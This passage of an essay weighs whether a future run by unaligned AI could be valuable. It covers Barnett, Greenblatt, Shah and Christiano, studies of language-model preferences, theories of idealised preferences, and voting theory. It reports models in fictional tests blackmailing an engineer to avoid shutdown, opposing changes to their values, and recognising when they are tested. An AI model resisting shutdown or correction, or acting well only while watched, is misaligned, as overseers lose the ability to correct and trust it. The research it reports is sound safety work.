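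Adding the values of different goods can also rank futures exactly as multiplying their amounts does. This happens if each good is worth the logarithm of its amount, in which case any future with none of one good comes last. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore matters less than how bad it is to have none of a particular good. A lack of consciousness plausibly ruins everything else, since friendships that nobody experiences seem worthless, but a future without music could plausibly still be very good. Knowing which goods an agent would leave out is thus more useful than a general claim that value is or isn't fragile.

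If goods add up, the machine in Yudkowsky's earlier example, which pursues 10 of 245 components, achieves √(10/245), or about 20 per cent, of the best possible total. That assumes none of the other 235 can fall below zero. If one of them is freedom from pain, it can be negative, and so can the total, even though goods add up.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett's 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, challenges the assumption that a future without human preferences would be nearly worthless. He uses "unaligned" to describe AIs that do not share human preferences. He argues mainly against total utilitarians who take it for granted that such AIs would waste the universe.

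A total utilitarian counts any being that is conscious or, on some versions of the view, any being that has preferences. Aligned AIs would satisfy human preferences and unaligned AIs would satisfy their own, so preferences would be satisfied in either future. A total utilitarian who prefers the aligned future therefore needs a further reason. Barnett considers two possible reasons, that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious and that they are more likely to want to create other conscious beings.

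Barnett finds the first reason weak. A civilisation of paperclip makers might enjoy making paperclips. A desire for a luxury wristwatch does not seem much nobler than a desire for a paperclip, yet a utilitarian counts the satisfaction of getting the watch. Consciousness also does not seem to be a rare accident. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Leading theories of consciousness describe it as a kind of information processing that machines could share. Barnett states his view more briefly in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he again uses physicalist views of consciousness to argue that humans and unaligned AIs have comparable moral value.

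Barnett also doubts that unaligned AIs would have anything like random goals. Developers train models largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable, so he expects the models' preferences to resemble human ones without matching them.

Second, he thinks people are not very utilitarian either. Apart from wanting children, few people say they want to create more conscious beings, and the most common reason people create them is for food. Most people would rather preserve wild habitats than change them for the sake of the animals that suffer there. People mainly spend money on themselves and their families. If they still do so when AIs do all the work, whether those AIs are conscious will depend mostly on whether conscious workers are cheaper, just as it would in an unaligned future.

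AIs might even be better utilitarians than people. They could lack some human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, and they might care more about reproducing. A vast population of moderately contented AIs could then have more total wellbeing than a small population of extremely rich humans.

Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that alignment is harmful by this standard above 30 per cent, and perhaps above 40.

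### Where the value would come from

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise that most value comes from satisfying ordinary preferences. He expects nearly all of it to come from agents who deliberately try to create value, because a given amount of computing power can produce far more wellbeing when someone designs the computation for that purpose.

Suppose that deliberate use of a resource produces 1,000 times as much wellbeing as ordinary use. A universe of contented paperclip makers, none of whom tries to create wellbeing, would score 0.1 on the 100-point scale. A human future that devotes 1 per cent of its resources to creating wellbeing would score about 1.1, eleven times as much. If the AIs devoted 2 per cent to it, their future would score about 2.1. These figures are invented, but they show that Greenblatt's reply leaves the dispute open, because the answer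 depends on whether humans or AIs would put more effort into creating good lives. Greenblatt said that his considerations did not make a clear case against unaligned AI.

Greenblatt favours humans because he thinks their present habits are a poor guide to what they will want after much more thought, perhaps over millions of years and with greatly enhanced minds. He therefore disputes Barnett's inference from how people spend money today. He expects thoughtful humans to converge towards something like his own values, and expects less of that from AIs. He guessed that control by other humans would reduce the future's value, judged by his own values, by a factor of 5 to 20, and that control by unaligned AIs would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. On the 100-point scale, humans would score 5 to 20 and AIs 1 to 5. Barnett, a moral anti-realist, doubts that reflection leads anywhere in particular.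 He asks why someone willing to leave reflection to future humans should refuse to leave it to AIs.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputes the claim that AIs are about as likely as humans to hold utilitarian values. His toy model has a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold a thousand, including his own. An aligned AI gives his values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI has values picked at random from the million, so it gives his an expected weight of one in a million. Anyone whose values already have some human support therefore does worse, in expectation, with an unaligned AI.

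Barnett answers that the same reasoning would count against the next generation of humans, whose values will also differ from ours. He also doubts that utilitarianism would disappear if values were drawn afresh. Creating many good experiences is a simple idea, and he thinks many kinds of mind might arrive at it, much as many civilisations might build pyramids. Shah thinks that humans arrived at it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack. In today's training methods, a separate procedure adjusts the model after it acts, and the model never receives the reward as an input. Pleasure and pain may be evolution's solution to a problem that AI developers do not have. Shah gave something like this about a 20 per cent chance of being right, and called the number very made up. Barnett puts less weight on empathy because explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally,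 to be more common among autistic people.

Another commenter made a practical reply that doesn't dispute any of Barnett's premises. If humans keep control and later find that AIs with alien goals would make a better future, they can still build those AIs, whereas handing control to such AIs is hard to undo. Barnett says that keeping this option is worthwhile only if humans would use it well. That is fair, but even a modest chance that they would is a reason to wait.

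Late in the exchange, Barnett and Shah turned out to have been imagining different kinds of AI. Barnett's unaligned AIs had gone through ordinary commercial training to be helpful and harmless, and they differed from their users roughly as employees differ from their employers. Shah said he might well agree about those AIs, and that he would call the outcome fairly successful alignment. Barnett's essay is therefore much more persuasive about trained models than about paperclip maximisers. It shows that, by total utilitarian standards, an unaligned future needn't be worth 0. But it gives little reason to expect a high value, because on a linear view the incidental satisfactions of either humans or AIs would be a tiny fraction of what is possible.

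### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs people should be happy to leave the universe to. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control is better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is given a value of zero, handing control to a good successor must be more than 90 per cent as good as handing it to an aligned AI.

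Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 per cent of the value that people lose by failing to align them, and said that more thought could move the figure to 0 or above 90. An average of 25 per cent could mean that every unaligned AI is mediocre, or that about a quarter of them are nearly as good as aligned AIs and the rest are worthless. In the second case, it would be very useful to know which are which.

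Christiano separates two questions that people sympathetic to AIs tend to merge, which are whether an AI's welfare matters and whether it would do good things with the universe. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice of ruler. This weakens the inference from "AIs may be conscious" to "their future would be good". He also thinks, as Greenblatt does, that if an AI creates conscious beings while pursuing some other goal, the result will contain very little value because nobody is trying to produce value.

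Christiano thinks comparing AIs to companies is just as realistic as comparing them to children who will grow up to make strange art among the stars, which is how many people see them. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some meaningless descendant of profit. He thinks neither comparison is accurate, but the one to companies shows how little the one to children proves. He also worries that companies will build AIs to seem lovable, so that anyone who questions whether the automated PepsiCo should inherit the universe will seem cruel.

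Yet he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, such as a simulated civilisation. In his example, researchers simulate the Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produces intelligent beings with a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. Then they show these beings the real world and hand it over. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its own planet and get another from someone else's simulation, and all of them would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction.

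One flaw is that selfish civilisations would keep their own planet and take a second one. To fix this, Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and releasing only those who would themselves release others. If one civilisation in ten passes, researchers would need about ten attempts to find one that does.

Two arguments support taking part. The first is the golden rule. If we were in others' place, we would want them to give us a chance, so we should give them one. The second is that we can't be sure if we are the researchers deciding whether to release someone, or are inside a simulation while someone decides whether to release us. If we are inside, we get out by being willing to release others.

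Christiano calls this way of building an AI hideously intractable and the argument completely insane, so it would be unfair to judge it as an engineering plan. One reader pointed out a difficulty even with the thought experiment. The researchers would have to predict what the simulated people would do with a simulation of their own, without being able to run all of it, and that could be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thinks testing individuals and small groups in many situations would be enough. Another reader objected that the simulated people would be good successors only because their values resembled ours, which makes them effectively aligned. But Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its operators want, and these people would be pursuing their own aims.

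The example shows at most that some unaligned agents would be good successors. Its appeal depends on the simulated people arising as we did, through evolution and social life, and language models have a very different origin. Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it lets people think for longer and hand over the universe later if that turns out to be right. He treats good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard.

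### What trained models prefer

Barnett's prediction about models trained on human writing is partly testable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two short descriptions of the world from a list of 500. The descriptions ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first.

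They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the others, the model's preferences are coherent in roughly the sense that the stamp collector's are not.

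Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes produced circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Larger models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

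Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. To compare how a model valued lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country, where N is the number of lives, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves had equal values. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also to future changes in their own values.

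The researchers then tried to replace one small model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played citizens with profiles from the US census. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on choices it had not been trained on. The trial suggests that developers can install a group's combined preferences in a model, but it does not show whether real citizens hold these preferences or would keep them on reflection.

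It is less clear that such preferences motivate a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the survey with seven newer models and again found coherent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. They ran each task twice, once with an outcome the model ranked high and once with one it ranked low. If these preferences motivated the models, they should have worked harder for the high-ranked outcomes. Judges who did not know which version was which picked the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

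The same models wrote better when told to make a strong effort, and that work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Their work was worse when it served harmful causes, of a kind that developers had probably trained them to avoid, and it won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work done for no cause. Some values therefore affect behaviour, but the detailed ranking of countries and religions that attracted so much attention apparently doesn't affect how much effort the models make. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed.

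Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices less hypothetical by requiring 20 models to begin the tasks they chose. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models chose the short one more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Almost all the models preferred questions that invited abstract reflection to questions that people had asked on Quora. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. When the researchers let them write about anything, 336 of 400 essays were classed as "contemplative", often about memory or attention.

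Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not readily explain many of these preferences, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and being honest. This inference is tentative because they could not compare the models with versions from before the later stages of training. They confirmed that more capable models have fewer circular preferences, but on one of the two sets of tasks the trend mostly disappeared once they excluded models with a strong bias towards the first or second option listed.

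Results also depend on how researchers measure preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from choices with uncertain results. The inferred preferences predicted the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numbers, such as how much a given person would pay for each of two items and how much would make that person indifferent to swapping them. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. Since the models were judging on someone else's behalf, this is only indirect evidence about their own preferences, but it suggests that a model can look coherent when it chooses between two options and less coherent when it has to give amounts.

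### Training a model to behave better

Developers try to give their models good goals, so a trained model's goals may not be arbitrary. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with one failure. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

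The models' behaviour depended heavily on how Anthropic trained them. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short account of the research, reports that in one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and adding the ethical reasoning to the same examples cut it to 3 per cent. In another set of examples, the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test without improving the results of separate audits.

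This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to give a model good goals, since the advice was about other people's problems and still changed how the model handled its own. But Data Points' *How Anthropic aligns its models* traces the blackmail to the model's initial training, mostly on human text, rather than to faulty rewards later on, which complicates Barnett's argument. Human writing contains plenty of moral ideas, but also plenty of characters who will do anything to survive. A model that learns from all of it will not have random goals, but it may not have the goals that readers of that writing would choose.

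### From a survey to a galaxy

The experiments make a literal paperclip maximiser seem unlikely to result from current training. They are much weaker evidence about what a trained model would do with great power, partly because power would give it different options. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 possible futures and gets 990 of them right, but rates ten terrible ones above all the rest. A survey that offers it two futures at random will include a terrible one about 2 per cent of the time, so the model will look about 98 per cent reliable. But if it can bring about any of the 1,000, it will choose a terrible one every time. A model that agrees with a citizens' assembly 90.6 per cent of the time could therefore bring about either a very good future or an awful one.

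The surveys also provide little evidence about how a model's preferences behave at large scale. Mazeika and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's logarithmic curve to quantities that make sense in a survey question, and a different curve could fit those just as well but rise much faster at larger quantities. If the logarithmic curve did hold everywhere, GPT-4o would value going from 10 lives to 100 as much as going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹, and its preferences would give it little reason to acquire distant galaxies.

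As long as people can retrain a model or switch it off, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well, so good behaviour is weak evidence about which goal it has. Many recent models can also tell when they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think that this affects their results less than most, because the "right" answer is easy to guess in a question about blackmail but hard to guess in a choice between sorting words and sorting more words. Experimenters cannot offer a model irreversible control of the world to see what it does, so any forecast of what it would do with that control has to extrapolate from choices it made while others could still correct it.

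## Idealising one person: the fully informed adviser

Guiding the future by people's idealised preferences requires working out what each person would want on reflection. Philosophers have worked on this question since at least the nineteenth century, usually by considering one person making an ordinary decision, such as whom to marry or what to drink. If reflection gives no definite answer for one person, combining the preferences of billions is unlikely to produce one.

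### From an ideal observer to an adviser

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, has consistent views, and has no personal interest or passion that would sway the verdict. The observer is otherwise a normal person. This description is the same for everybody, so it doesn't account for what Ann in particular cares about.

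In 1979 Richard Brandt asked which of a particular person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly faced the relevant facts, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Someone who wants to be a surgeon only because she has never pictured the hours might lose the desire, in which case Brandt would call it irrational.

It is hard to say how much this improved person must know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the requirements grow. She must understand the information she has about her options. To choose between two films, she would also need to know how each would affect her, which she can learn only by watching them. In the end she must know about every life open to her, have experienced all of them, and make no mistakes about how to get what she wants.

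By then she may have little in common with her original self. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose improved self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The improved self would happily spend the day on a hard problem, but doing so has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.

In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this by asking what the improved person would want her actual self to want, if she were in her actual self's position. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes this as a way around the conditional fallacy, which is roughly the mistake of judging what is good for someone now by what she would want after a change that also alters what is good for her. For example, a person who knew everything would not want to learn anything, but her actual self, who knows less, might benefit from taking a class.

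Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

But Railton doesn't specify how the adviser should decide what to want for someone else. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals, but not about what is good for the neighbour. If an adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self, we would conclude that he was cruel, not that hard labour was good for his actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer instead requires advice that the person could in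 principle reasonably accept, but he concludes that even this version fails to match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

### Idealising subjectivism

Railton's adviser is concerned with what is good for Lonnie. People also care about strangers, and about what happens after their own deaths, so an adviser on the far future would have to say what is worth valuing. Idealising subjectivism is the view that such an adviser could settle this. Carlsmith, who had held a similar view, stated it roughly as follows in 2021: X is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person A, if and only if, and because, A would have certain attitudes towards X after a certain idealisation.

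Idealising subjectivism differs from moral realism about why things are valuable. A realist might agree that well-informed people would all value kindness, but would think they had noticed a value that existed regardless of their attitudes. An idealising subjectivist thinks kindness is valuable, relative to those people, because they would value it.

"Relative to A" means that the value gives A reasons to act, but need not give reasons to anyone else. So a paperclip maximiser with full information and consistent goals makes no mistake, relative to itself, when it turns a galaxy into paperclips. The same goes for a perfectly consistent person who wants as much suffering as possible. This follows directly from idealising subjectivism, so anyone who can't accept it has a reason to reject the view.

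### Lives that one mind cannot compare

An adviser who has experienced every life open to a person may be impossible, as Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called this the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years.

Suppose the adviser has to compare all the first kisses a person might have. After several, she can no longer experience the next one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. Wiping her memory each time would keep every kiss fresh, but she would still have to remember them all afterwards to compare them. Someone who remembers a thousand first kisses may not feel about any of them as she did at the time.

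Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop, unlike someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Fully appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

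Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He adds that her objection applies only to theories that require the adviser to know everything. If the adviser knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing, the problem may disappear. The problem also matters less if we ask for only a rough ranking, since nobody needs to live both lives to know that forty years of freedom are better than forty years in a prison camp. For the far future, though, the hard comparisons are between kinds of life and mind that no human has experienced, and limiting the adviser to human capacities would leave many of these out.

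Rosati also doubts that people would care what their advisers wanted. For example, a tactless person's adviser has to empathise with her friends to understand how they feel when she lists their faults. If the tactless person herself has no empathy, she may care as little about the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would care about those of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self. Rosati thinks that such theories also tie a person too closely to her present motives and neglect her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are themselves among her motives. Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were relies on a similar idea. Neither Beaulieu's answer nor Yudkowsky's clause helps with a tactless person who has no wish to be kinder.

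### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what reason a subjectivist has to improve anyone's attitudes. We charge a watch because a charged watch is more likely to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a flat battery. Likewise, if a person's attitudes determine what is valuable, it is unclear why she should correct them.

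Subjectivists could say that idealised attitudes give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because a theory needs support beyond giving the right answers, and without it the idealisation looks ad hoc. He makes an exception for philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel defends idealisation against Enoch, despite having raised his own objection in 1994. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Information is useful because it lets her base her desire on the real marriage. She needs what Henry Sidgwick had called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

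Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, without needing any idea of which flavour should win. They want her to know how each flavour tastes to her, which is a fact about her and the ice cream, not about value. So a subjectivist can have a reason to inform people without assuming that there is already a right answer about what is good. Enoch defended his position in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

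Sobel's answer seems right for information, but it justifies only part of what people usually include in idealisation. It gives no reason to make someone calmer or more empathetic than she needs to be to understand her options, or to remove desires she is ashamed of. Also, the taster in the ice-cream test stays the same person throughout, whereas centuries of reflection would change her.

### Nobody to defer to

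Carlsmith considers what happens when idealisation changes the person. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines, which perform a computation that Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says that the computation is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but this can't show that galaxy Joe is right, because people who have been brainwashed also agree with the result.

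A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Full information presumably includes this novel. An altruist would call the change corruption before reading the novel and insight afterwards.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealisation. One is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person's attitudes are, and full information is the obvious candidate. But if what you know today doesn't settle which of two things to value for its own sake, it is hard to see why knowing everything would. Adding requirements, such as empathy or a cool head, means making value judgments that the facts don't settle either.

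We could instead use the procedure that the person favours now, but she may not favour any single one. This approach would also treat her present opinion about procedures as the only opinion of hers that couldn't be mistaken. Some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant for ever. It is unclear, too, why a desire about one's desires should take priority. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want it. Both are desires, so we need a reason to keep the second and delete the first.

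That leaves the procedure she would favour after idealisation, which is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. We could accept any procedure that she would endorse after going through it, but far too many would pass, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might believe the brainwashing had shown her what matters. There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealising. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a million and check their work.

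Carlsmith concludes that a person has many possible advisers, none with the final word, so she has to decide whom to trust and, in doing so, partly decides who to become. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. If he is right, a machine can't calculate a person's idealised preferences from her present mind alone, because they depend partly on a choice she hasn't made.

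### The same arguments in a different order

Even if everyone agreed on a procedure, its result could depend on the order of its steps. Experimenters have measured order effects in real people, but they can arise without lapses of attention or memory. Maya, in an example that uses ideas from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is deciding how to populate a star system. A life is worth living if its wellbeing is above 0.

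- The small world has a million people with wellbeing of 100 each.
- The middle world has the same million people, plus 999 million others with wellbeing of 1 each.
- The large world has a billion people with wellbeing of 2 each.

According to the addition argument, the large world is better than the small one. The middle world is at least as good as the small one, because it only adds lives worth living and harms nobody. The large world is better than the middle one, because it is more equal and its total is 2,000 million instead of 1,099 million.

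The flourishing argument favours the small world, where everybody has a wonderful life, over the large world, where everybody has a life barely worth living. No number of barely good lives could make up for the loss of all the wonderful ones.

Suppose Maya hears the addition argument first. She finds both steps convincing and accepts the conclusion. It surprises her, so she decides that her feelings about huge populations are unreliable, since nobody can picture a billion lives. When she later hears the flourishing argument, she notices that it relies on those feelings, so she keeps her view.

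Now suppose she hears the flourishing argument first and accepts it. When she then hears the addition argument, its conclusion seems plainly false to her, so she infers that one of its steps must be wrong. She decides that adding barely good lives can make a world worse.

In both cases Maya has heard the same two arguments, knows the same facts and has consistent views. She can also explain where the other Maya went wrong, so hearing everything again would probably change nothing. If she heard both arguments at once, she would see that she can't keep all her starting beliefs, but logic alone wouldn't settle which to drop. A more careful Maya might become less sure of her view after realising that she could have heard the arguments in the other order. That would be an improvement, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give each view, and neither argument helps with that.

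### Keeping only the shared verdicts

An adviser could try to avoid the problem by acting only on verdicts that both versions of Maya share. Suppose Maya has a galaxy of such star systems. If she heard the addition argument first, she scores a galaxy of large worlds at 100 and a galaxy of small worlds at 5. If she heard the flourishing argument first, she scores the large worlds at 10 and the small ones at 100. In both cases, paperclips and empty star systems score 0, and mixtures score in proportion to what they contain.

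| Choice | Addition argument first | Flourishing argument first | Shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small worlds or paperclips | Small worlds | Small worlds | Small worlds |
| Large worlds or paperclips | Large worlds | Large worlds | Large worlds |
| Half small and half large, or a quarter of each and the rest empty | Half and half | Half and half | Half and half |
| Half small and half large, or all small | Half and half | All small | None |
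| All large or all small | All large | All small | None |

The rule excludes paperclips and waste, but it doesn't settle how to divide the galaxy between large and small worlds, because every additional large world pleases one Maya and disappoints the other. Nearly all the value depends on that division. If the adviser follows the wrong Maya completely, the future scores only 5 or 10 by the other's standard, which isn't much better than paperclips.

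An even split would score 52.5 with one Maya and 55 with the other, but we would need a further rule to choose it. If we picked the option with the highest combined score, large worlds would fill the galaxy, with 110 to small worlds' 105. If the Maya who heard the flourishing argument first scored large worlds at 4 rather than 10, small worlds would fill it instead, with 105 to 104.

More arguments mean more possible Mayas, since even ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. If the adviser needs all of them to agree, a single eccentric Maya can block anything. Carlsmith suggests that a preponderance of a person's possible selves might be enough, and he doubts that many of his own would want to spend their resources eating bricks. But somebody would have to decide how large a majority is enough and which possible selves to count.

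### What an adviser can correct

None of this casts much doubt on correcting factual mistakes. Carlsmith's example is Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot without feelings. On a larger scale, a civilisation might fill galaxies with machines it believed were happy. If the machines felt nothing, an adviser who knew this would prevent what the civilisation itself would consider an enormous loss, and it wouldn't matter much which idealisation had produced the adviser.

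Mistakes about means are equally clear, as when Lonnie reaches for the milk. Inconsistency is a harder case. An adviser can show the stamp collector from the first section that her circular preferences will cost her money, and she will probably want to break the circle. But she can break it in three places, just as Maya can give up any of several beliefs, and consistency gives no reason to choose one over another.

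The adviser also can't settle which experiences count as insight or how much a person should let reflection change her. Someone with few firm convictions can reasonably reflect as much as possible, because if all reflection procedures lead to the same values she gains by finding them, and if they don't she has nothing to lose. But someone who is already sure that torture is wrong, for example, could lose that conviction to a procedure with no special authority, which would be a loss by her present values.

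She could limit the risk by starting with changes that nearly every version of her would welcome, such as better information and more sleep, and by having each version of herself approve the next. Yudkowsky's machine takes similar steps when it works out what Fred would count as wisdom. Small steps make it easier to stop or turn back, but a long enough series of them could still lead to galaxy Joe. Before anyone acts on her idealised preferences, she would have to say which of her convictions reflection must not change, or have time to find out as she goes.

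## Combining many people: three groups and a thousand galaxies

Maya could end up with either of two sets of values, depending on which argument she heard first. Even if each person reached a single settled view, someone would still have to combine billions of views into one plan, and the rule they chose for combining them could change how nearly every galaxy is used.

In a simple example, three groups have to decide what to do with a thousand galaxies. Group A is 40 per cent of the population and wants human communities. Ten galaxies would satisfy it completely. Group B, 35 per cent, wants as many happy minds as possible. Group C, 25 per cent, wants as much untouched nature as possible. B and C have linear views, so the thousandth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. Each group has only a faint preference between the other two uses. The example leaves aside the question of whose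 preferences should count.

### Voting on one use for everything

Suppose first that all thousand galaxies must have the same use. The groups rank the uses like this:

- A (40%): communities, minds, nature
- B (35%): minds, nature, communities
- C (25%): nature, communities, minds

Communities beat minds by 65 to 35, minds beat nature by 75 to 25, and nature beats communities by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences are circular, like the stamp collector's, although each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If people decide by two successive votes, whoever sets the order can get any result. For example, nature wins if the first vote is between communities and minds and the second is between the winner and nature.

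Other voting rules always produce a winner, but the winner depends on the rule. The Borda count gives a use two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. Minds win under this rule, with 110 points per hundred voters, against 105 for communities and 85 for nature. Instant runoff eliminates nature, which has the fewest first places. C's votes then pass to communities, and communities win. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

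The result of a Borda count also depends on how someone divides up the options, even when nobody's values change. Suppose the list includes communities twice, once with red roofs and once with blue, and everyone slightly prefers red. With four options, a first place earns three points, and red-roofed communities beat minds by 205 to 145.

This matters in practice because developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They fit a scoring function to the choices, then train the model to write answers that score well. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the standard method would rank answers exactly as a Borda count does if it had unlimited data and could give each answer any score. It is therefore sensitive to near-duplicates, which are common when a model writes the answers. One fix is to give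 less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but somebody has to decide what counts as close. Somebody would have to make the same decision about the possible uses of a galaxy, which don't come in a natural list.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to handle circles, called a maximal lottery. It picks an option at random, with the odds set so that no other option or lottery would beat it by majority on average. Here it gives communities a 50 per cent chance, minds 20 per cent and nature 30 per cent. But the galaxies can be divided, and if A got 10 and B and C got 495 each, all three groups would do better than they could expect from the lottery.

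Voting on divisions doesn't remove the circle, though, because any two groups form a majority. Suppose the original plan gives 10 galaxies to A, 990 to B and none to C. B and C would both prefer a plan that gives A none, B 995 and C 5. A and C would then both prefer a plan that gives A 5, B none and C 995. A and B would then vote to return to the original plan.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this kind of trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that we might want a rule for combining rankings to meet:

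- It works for every possible combination of consistent rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the combined ranking always follows.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions if there are at least three options and more than one person. Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition, and the Borda count fails the last. For example, if C falsely claimed to prefer communities to nature, communities would overtake minds by 130 points to 110, even though no group's ranking of communities against minds had changed. C has a reason to do this because it prefers communities to minds.

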